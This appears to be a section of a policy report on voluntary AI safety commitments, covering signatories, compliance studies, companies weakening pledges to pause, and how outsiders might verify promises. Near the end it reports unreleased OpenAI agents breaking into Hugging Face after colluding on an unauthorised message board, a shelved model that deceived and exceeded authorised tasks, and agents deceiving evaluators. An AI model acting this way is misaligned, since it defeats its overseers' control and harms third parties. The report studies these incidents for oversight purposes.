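- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.
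- President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

### Signatories, absences and stated reasons

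| Agreement | Who could sign | Who signed | Notable absences and stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Companies that negotiated with the White House | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No known refusals |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI organisations worldwide, with no fixed list | First 16: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | No known refusals |
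| EU Code, 2025 | Any provider of general-purpose AI models | 21 companies in full by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety chapter only | Meta: legal uncertainty and terms that go beyond the AI Act. xAI, on the rest of the Code: harm to innovation and overreach on copyright. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek: unexplained |
| Accord, 2026 | Executives at a White House lunch, though its terms address every frontier developer | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign: unexplained |

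The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists the companies that signed in September 2023, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists those that signed in Seoul. The Seoul list grew in February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

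The White House negotiated the 2023 commitments with particular companies, so some developers that did not sign may never have had the chance. Smaller developers have since complained about being left out. In August 2026 the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed an unpublished framework for evaluating AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned the secrecy could give some companies a head start.

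### Meta's refusal and xAI's partial signature

Companies that refuse to sign the EU Code still have to obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show by other means that they comply. The Code is therefore only partly voluntary in the sense used here, because companies are choosing how to prove that they meet existing legal obligations.

Signing the EU code of practice brings AI developers less paperwork and more legal certainty. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Firms had a similar reason to join the 33/50 pollution programme, since members faced fewer inspections. The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code.

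Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as signatories, and Meta was still not among them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It complained that other requirements were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules went too far, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. An all-or-nothing Code might have lost xAI's signature on safety because of a dispute over copyright. Google signed all three chapters despite its own warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences.

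Meta's and xAI's stated reasons concern cost and legal risk. They are not evidence of crowding out, although a company would be unlikely to announce that regulation had made it care less about safety.

The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much of frontier AI development the Code covers. The European Commission's page listed 28 companies in April 2026. By September, eight names had gone, none of them a major AI developer, and one had been added. The EU's AI Pact, which asks organisations to prepare early for the AI Act, had more than 230 pledgers by December 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), but 18 per cent of them used AI systems without supplying any.

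### Microsoft and Amazon at the White House

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the idea for the Accord and circulated a draft, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

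Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also lists executives from AMD and Palantir among those who attended without signing, but does not say why any of them did not sign.

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the other three agreements, so they do not seem to object to safety commitments in general. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI also agreed to let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

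Competition law is one possible reason for staying out, but there is no evidence that it deterred Microsoft or Amazon, and the six signatories face the same legal risk. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that plaintiffs have already sued over companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

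A signature is also weak evidence of how seriously a company takes the danger. Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed shortly after calling for developers to slow down or let safety measures catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg signed too, although they had played down fears of runaway AI, according to AP's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

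Meta's choices fit Potoski and Prakash's expectation that stricter standards attract fewer members. Meta refused to sign a Code backed by a regulator and helped write an Accord with no penalties. But Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, so strictness cannot explain the whole pattern.

Their missing signatures may also matter less than they seem to, because the Accord demands little. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that they used the firmer "will" only when promising to hold meetings. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that no federal agency supervises compliance. The original text also had no timetable, although deadlines for hiring auditors followed in December.

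### Which models the promises cover

A company can sign an agreement that doesn't cover many of its models. The July 2023 commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Fist (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out that they would not cover a new model as capable as GPT-4.

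The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compared each new model with the most advanced one the same company had produced, so it could cover new models from companies behind the frontier. Suppose we could score models by overall power, and the best released model in the industry scores 80. If a smaller company whose best model scores 60 builds one that scores 70, the September terms cover the new model but the July terms don't.

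The September wording may have opened another gap. If a company builds a model that scores 90, keeps it for internal use, and then releases one that scores 85, the released model is weaker than the company's best, so the model-specific promises do not apply to it. The red-teaming promise covers only "major public releases", so it does not apply to the internal model. The company would still have promised to protect the internal model's weights from theft.

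This gap exists only if "current" means the company's best model at the time of each release. If it means the best model in September 2023, the promises cover almost every important model released since. The text could mean either, and the example is not evidence that any company has used the gap.

The narrow scope could also reduce additionality. A company has good reason to test its new flagship model even without a promise, because a public failure would be embarrassing and expensive. But the comparison with selective enrolment in Mexico is imperfect, because landholders there left out the forest they were most likely to clear, whereas AI companies committed their most capable models, which are probably also their most dangerous.

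Later agreements say more about models that a company uses only internally. They say less about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

| Agreement | Models covered | Internal use | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful than the industry's current best | Protect weights from theft; red-teaming promise covers public releases | No rule on when to release weights |
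| White House, September 2023 | More powerful than the company's current best | Same as July | Same as July |
| Seoul, 2024 | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | No separate rule |
| EU Code, safety chapter | The most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk | The Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market | The Act's exemptions for open models do not apply to models with systemic risk |
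| Accord, 2026 | Frontier models | Monitor models during training as well as deployment | No separate rule |

The Seoul signatories made the strongest promise about internal models. They agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Under that promise, not releasing a dangerous model would not be enough. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that wants to continue developing a model can set them high.

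Open-weight models need different precautions because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) criticised the July 2023 promises for leaving out how companies should decide whether to release weights. It also noted that the companies had not promised to act on red-teaming results when deciding whether to deploy a model.

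The Seoul commitments partly fixed this, since they say a company should not release a model in any form if its risks exceed the company's threshold. They require companies to consider foreseeable misuse, but not specifically to test what happens after someone modifies the model. Signatories evidently did not see the commitments as a ban on open release. The Technology Innovation Institute, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, restated its commitment to open-source models when it signed.

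The Accord has a different problem with additionality. The six companies had already adopted several of its recommended practices, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Leading developers had internal controls, for example, though these did not always work. For those practices, the signatories are like the woman who was paid for the 16 hectares she already meant to keep. The outside auditor and the independent board committee are more likely to require something new.

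### What one holdout can cost

A landholder who stays out of a forest scheme usually puts only her own trees at risk. If she clears 4 hectares, her neighbours' forest is still standing. An AI developer that stays out of a safety commitment could do much more damage. If its model helped someone start a pandemic, for instance, other companies' precautions would not undo the harm.

Imagine five developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster over some period if it takes no precautions, and a 1 per cent chance if it signs an agreement and keeps it. Assume that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

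1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₅)

where each *p* is one developer's risk. The last column of the table shows what happens if one developer is more reckless and has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster without precautions.

| Who signs and complies | All developers equally risky | One developer more reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41% | 54% |
| Four sign; in the last column, the reckless one stays out | 14% | 33% |
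| All five | 5% | 5% |

When the developers are equally risky, four signatories achieve about three-quarters of the risk reduction that all five could, although the remaining risk is nearly three times what it would be if the fifth also signed. When the holdout is more reckless than the others, the four achieve less than half of the possible reduction and cannot bring the total risk below 30 per cent, however careful they are.

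A reckless developer may also be especially likely to stay out, since it would have to change the most. Conservation schemes have the same selection problem, but missing the wrong participant usually does less harm there. One exception is a farmer who lets cattle into a stream, which can contaminate the drinking water of everyone downstream, however many neighbours have built fences.

The example optimistically assumes that the holdout has no effect on the others. A landholder who clears her forest does not usually make it more expensive for her neighbours to keep theirs, but an AI company that skips precautions might release its model sooner and take customers from more careful companies. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choices.

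Homeland Security Newswire observes that nothing in the Accord changes the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing the limits of what their models can do. The Amazon Soy Moratorium was better protected against competitive pressure while it lasted, because nearly all the major buyers belonged.

### Whether a few signatories can cover the frontier

The usual reply to concerns about low participation is that an agreement doesn't need many members if the industry is concentrated. The 33/50 programme covered most of the pollution it targeted, although few of the invited firms joined. Frontier AI may be even more concentrated. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the strongest publicly available models, signed all four agreements.

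This reply is convincing for dangers that arise first, or only, in the most powerful models, but weaker for abilities that other developers can soon match, especially if they release open-weight models.

Chinese developers are largely missing from the agreements. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first 16 Seoul signatories. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the EU Code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and none was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models.

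Some of these companies may not have refused to sign. The Accord came out of a White House lunch for American executives, so Chinese companies had no obvious way to join. The EU Code is open to them, but their reasons for not signing are unexplained. A company can also take precautions without signing anything, so its absence is not evidence that it is reckless.

The Seoul commitments might not cover every powerful model a signatory develops. They define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this excludes a model slightly behind the most advanced ones, even if it is more powerful than any model that existed when the companies signed.

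Some open-weight developers have signed the agreements. Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, and Meta, which has released the weights of many of its models, signed all the agreements except the Code.

The current signatories therefore develop most of the leading models at any given time, but a dangerous ability that first appears in one of their models could later appear in an open-weight model from a developer that has made no commitments. The signatories' precautions can still be valuable if others use the delay well, for example to fix software flaws that the new models can exploit. To protect the public for longer, an agreement would have to include the developers close behind, and one signature from them would extend that protection more than dozens from small firms that do not train advanced models.

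## Whether AI developers kept their commitments as outside pressures changed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

### Scores for the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 smaller promises, such as hiring outsiders to red-team a model or running a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each promise if evidence it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had kept the promise. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and promise. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest.

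| When companies signed | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (seven companies) | 69% | Inflection 37%, OpenAI 83% |
| September 2023 (eight companies) | 45% | Adobe and Stability AI 37%, IBM 53% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 13% | |

The overall average was 53 per cent. OpenAI's exact score was 83.3 per cent and Apple's was 13.3.

The July signatories did better, although both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the promises more closely. If so, the gap is another case of the selection problem. All the July signatories except Inflection also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, so the study cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of membership.

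Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17 per cent if Palantir gets no marks, as in the paper's text, or 23 per cent if it gets full marks, as in the paper's table. At least ten companies scored zero. The next lowest average, 34 per cent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws in AI systems, where eight companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. Companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments, and they have good reason to keep some details of their security secret. Some do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. But companies have little reason to keep rewards secret, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. The low score on rewards is therefore better evidence of non-compliance than the lower score on security.

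Companies can also score highly without having changed what they do. They averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them made no models that produce either and got most of their points automatically. Every company reported what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them. The study measured published evidence of compliance, so it cannot show how much the companies changed because of their promises.

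### Grades in July 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the companies' overall grades and their grades for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
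|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

These grades measure how safe the experts think each company's practices are, so a low grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke a promise. DeepSeek, for instance, signed none of the four main agreements. The experts may also be stricter than most. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models.

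The index provides evidence of non-compliance with the Seoul commitments, whose signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, has no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework.

Its most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which did publish frameworks, had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels. Some had made those pledges depend on what competitors do.

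### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, Anthropic made a series of conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before continuing. Many readers took this to mean that it would stop development if the safeguards weren't ready.

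Anthropic (2026) has published a history of the policy, which includes several earlier changes:

- In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between safety evaluations from three months to six. It disclosed that its latest evaluations had been three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one.
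- In May 2025 it decided that its next level of security did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. It put that level into effect the same month.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the safeguards needed for more capable models.

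The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" if careful companies paused and others did not. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

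Anthropic also added new obligations. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, and it will grade its own progress toward them. It describes those goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

Outsiders disagree about whether the change was an improvement. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the promise to pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

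### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
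- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or ahead. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but it has not committed to this. If it justified going ahead partly by the risks other companies were already creating, it would have to explain this publicly and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee it.

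This resembles the conditional cooperator in Han's models, who works safely only with others who do the same. That strategy gives rivals a reason to be careful, but it requires knowing what they are doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

The second promise is also fragile because it depends on every competitor. In the earlier example of five equally risky developers, if the four careful ones all had a clause like Anthropic's, the holdout would free them to drop their precautions without breaking a promise. If all four did, the chance of disaster would rise from 14 to 41 per cent.

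### Disputed breaches at OpenAI, Google and xAI

A company can also leave a promise in place and fail to follow it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three possible cases found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

xAI's is the clearest. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. It was six months late in meeting its Seoul deadline for a complete framework. One week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

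In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said its rules were ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly supports both sides. It requires the safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale, with no condition about autonomy. However, its description of the danger mentions models that combine cyber skills with long-range autonomy. The critics have the better reading because the requirement itself omits the condition, but the dispute was at least partly about drafting.

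In the same month, Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations after any material improvement in performance. It first said that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, then said that it had run additional ones. If it did run them, it kept its promise to evaluate, but users could not see the results when the update came out.

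### Pauses at OpenAI and a shelved model

OpenAI did hold back some of its work later in 2026. In August it disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

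OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying, "We wanted to take the time necessary to meet those standards." Many projects involving Astra also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard.

The pause was partial, and OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was definitely at the Critical level. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched a model called GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The pause is evidence that the framework, or the concerns behind it, influenced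 OpenAI's decisions, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would have kept the full promise however much it stood to lose.

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not met the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow the release of new models.

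OpenAI shelved the model although no law is known to have required it, which is good evidence against the idea that the company will release anything that sells. But OpenAI may have had reasons other than conscience. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, which could also make it a bad product. After the Hugging Face break-in, another incident would have done more damage to OpenAI's reputation. Some of its employees had also resigned, and former researchers were issuing public warnings.

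Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### Why the promises weakened

The table tests four explanations for each retreat.

| Retreat | Keeping the promise became more costly | The company never meant it to bind | Legal substitution | Crowding out |
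|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause | Strong evidence | Partly true | Unlikely | No direct evidence |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened pledges to pause | Plausible | Possible | Unlikely | No direct evidence |
| xAI released a model above its own limit | Little sign of a change | Plausible | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Anthropic mainly attributes the change to the disadvantage of restricting itself when its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, so competition alone cannot explain why it changed the policy when it did.

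Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote about it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He says that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The company would then have been expected to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. He thought it could do this in time only by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

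A conditional promise is easy to keep until its condition is close to being met. A landholder can easily promise not to clear a forest that nobody wants to farm, but the promise becomes harder to keep when a new road makes the land worth farming. For Anthropic, improvements in its own models had a similar effect. The same may be true of OpenAI, which began rewriting its framework as its models reached the thresholds.

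Karnofsky also gives some support to the second explanation. He says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He never saw a voluntary pause as a main aim of such policies. But he accepts that many people thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

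Staff evidently took the promise seriously. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a pause. Staff would have had no reason to feel that pressure if they had all regarded the promise as empty. Karnofsky believes the pressure did not lead Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

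He also wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. OpenAI's pauses later that year are partial evidence against this, since OpenAI complained that they put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the pauses with known end dates lasted less than a month in total, and they followed security incidents.

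There is much less evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta. The index reports that they weakened their pledges but doesn't explain their reasons in detail, so any of several explanations could be right. The timing is more helpful for xAI, which released a model that exceeded its limit a week after publishing the limit. Competition is unlikely to have changed much in that week, and a week is very short for an external incentive to weaken anyone's values. Either xAI did not intend the limit to cover coding models, as it says, or it did not treat the limit as binding.

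### What companies published as the laws took effect

Companies intended the 2023 White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the text archived by the White House. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, took effect in January 2026. There is therefore a serious possibility that laws have replaced the voluntary commitments.

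| Company | Before SB 53 took effect | As it took effect, or later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A voluntary policy with an implied promise to pause | A separate document for its legal duties, and a voluntary policy with risk reports but no general promise to pause |
| OpenAI | A voluntary framework that requires a halt at the Critical level | A separate document for its legal duties, with the voluntary framework kept but under revision |
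| xAI | A draft consisting largely of placeholders, then a fuller version | Further updates |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Earlier frameworks | Fuller frameworks, but weaker pledges to pause |

Legal substitution doesn't explain the retreats. If it did, companies would have dropped the promises that the new laws covered and continued the same conduct under the law. The laws mainly cover publishing frameworks and following them, and companies have published more. They weakened their promises to pause, and Karnofsky says no regulation has come close to requiring a pause.

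Anthropic said that it could not keep some of its promises alone and that government action had been too slow. This explanation is nearly the opposite of legal substitution. Anthropic's policy now covers only its main measures against catastrophic risk, and separate documents cover any further legal duties.

The 2023 commitments have not clearly expired. No federal law replaced them. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a risk framework, but that is very different from promising to label AI-generated images or reward people who find flaws, so the law overlaps far too little with the eight commitments to justify abandoning all of them. The EU's rules overlap more, but they apply in a different jurisdiction.

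SB 53 may also have discouraged detailed promises. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow a published framework, so a company that makes a detailed promise in its legal framework takes a risk it could avoid by being vague. Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework significantly thinner than its voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels.

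OpenAI has also separated its legal framework from its voluntary one. When it announced the legal framework in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the voluntary framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. The legal framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, while the voluntary one also covers models still under development.

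A company as motivated to pursue safety as before could still write a cautious legal document to avoid fines, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53. But because the legal and voluntary documents are separate, companies can weaken their most demanding promises without breaking the law, as long as those promises appear only in the voluntary one.

### Whether a company has motivation to lose

A company's ethical motivation has to come from its people and routines. Its founders may have started it partly for ethical reasons, its staff may have joined for the same reasons, and its routines may give safety teams influence that doesn't depend on the current managers. An incentive could weaken any of these.

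AI companies probably differ a great deal in how much they want to reduce risk. Karnofsky contrasts companies like Anthropic, where he says many people sincerely want to reduce risk, with companies that make commitments to look good and have "little intrinsic interest in risk reduction". He expects the second kind to abandon a promise as soon as it starts to constrain them. Such a company has almost no intrinsic motivation for an incentive to crowd out, so non-compliance explains its broken promises better than lost motivation does.

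Karnofsky's warning about rigid rules is the nearest thing in his account to crowding out. Staff who think a safety requirement is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, or turn against safety policies in general. This resembles Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's point that people often resist incentives that seem to control them. However, Anthropic imposed these rules on itself, so they are not an external incentive as defined here. Karnofsky also reports distorted judgements and poor priorities, but does not say that his colleagues came to care less about safety.

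Karnofsky credits the same policy with increasing Anthropic's efforts to prevent jailbreaks, which trick models into ignoring their safeguards. To meet its promise on chemical and biological weapons, the company had to make its models much harder to jailbreak, which required help from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy. He is judging his own employer's work, but his account suggests that a demanding promise can strengthen people's efforts when they think they can meet it.

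Commercial success could weaken motivation too, since market rewards are also external incentives. Gallagher cites an argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that even a company founded to promote safety has to behave like a profit maximiser to keep the investors and computing power it needs. By that argument, managers might release a model because they fear losing their funding, even if they care about safety as much as ever.

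A company's motivation can also weaken without any individual's weakening, if the employees who care most about safety resign and people who care less replace them. The resignations at OpenAI raise this possibility but do not show that it happened. To find out, researchers would need to know who left, why, and who took over their work.

To get better evidence of crowding out, researchers could start by confidentially surveying the same employees before and after a new law or a large investment. They could also track how much staff time and computing power a company devotes to risks that the law doesn't cover. If a company complied with the law but cut this other work, and similar companies not subject to the law didn't cut theirs, it would be reasonable to suspect lost motivation. Nobody has published a comparison like this for AI developers.

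The most direct test would come if a law were overridden. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 and companies then published less than they had in early 2025, either crowding out or tougher competition could explain the drop. It would be hard to tell which, because the law covers the leading American developers and leaves few similar, unaffected companies to compare them with.

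OpenAI has proposed shared safety standards so that companies taking more precautions do not fall behind. It says it paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable rules. Shared standards could also help show whether promises to pause weakened because of competition or because companies lost motivation. If competition was the reason, companies should be willing to make the promises again once their rivals are bound by the same terms. A company that had lost its motivation would be more likely to lobby for weak standards and do no more than they required.

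## Verification of AI developers' safety commitments

Shared standards would reassure a careful company only if it could find out whether its rivals were following them. Anyone can check that a company has published a safety policy, but outsiders can't check whether it has paused a training run unless the company gives them access.

### What outsiders can check

| Promise | Who could check it | Access they would need | What would stay hidden |
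|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document, such as a safety framework | Anyone | The document | Whether staff follow it |
| Test a model, or keep its scores within a limit | Researchers, for released models; government testers or invited evaluators, for unreleased ones | The exact version of the model that the company uses | Tests the company ran but did not report, and behaviour that the tests missed |
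| Protect model weights from theft | Security specialists | Computer systems, access records and permission to attempt a break-in | Details that would help thieves, and thefts that left no trace |
| Behave in a certain way internally, such as pausing training | Evaluators inside the company, or employees who speak out | Internal records, unfinished models and interviews with staff | Decisions that nobody wrote down, and managers' motives |

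Precise public promises are the easiest to check. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of breaking its limit on model dishonesty because it knew both the limit and the model's score. If xAI had promised only to make its models "honest", the accusation would have been much harder to support.

A good test result can mislead, because the company may have left out worse results or the model may have deceived the testers. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* mentions emerging reports of AI agents deceiving their human evaluators. Outsiders also have to trust that the company is running the same model that was tested.

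*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already have in production. But they are dependable only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not highly skilled attackers. A voluntary scheme that relied on them would therefore be less dependable for companies with something to hide, since those companies would have reason not to cooperate.

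Wang and colleagues found that security is hard to judge from public evidence. An inspector with confidential access could tell whether a company has poor security or good security that it keeps secret, but the public would have to trust the inspector's conclusion.

Evaluators with inside access can learn much more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nobody could have learned this by testing OpenAI's public products. However, METR investigated after the break-in, so its work could help explain the failure but not prevent it.

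Employees may also notice things that auditors miss. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

### The Accord's deadlines and other current checks

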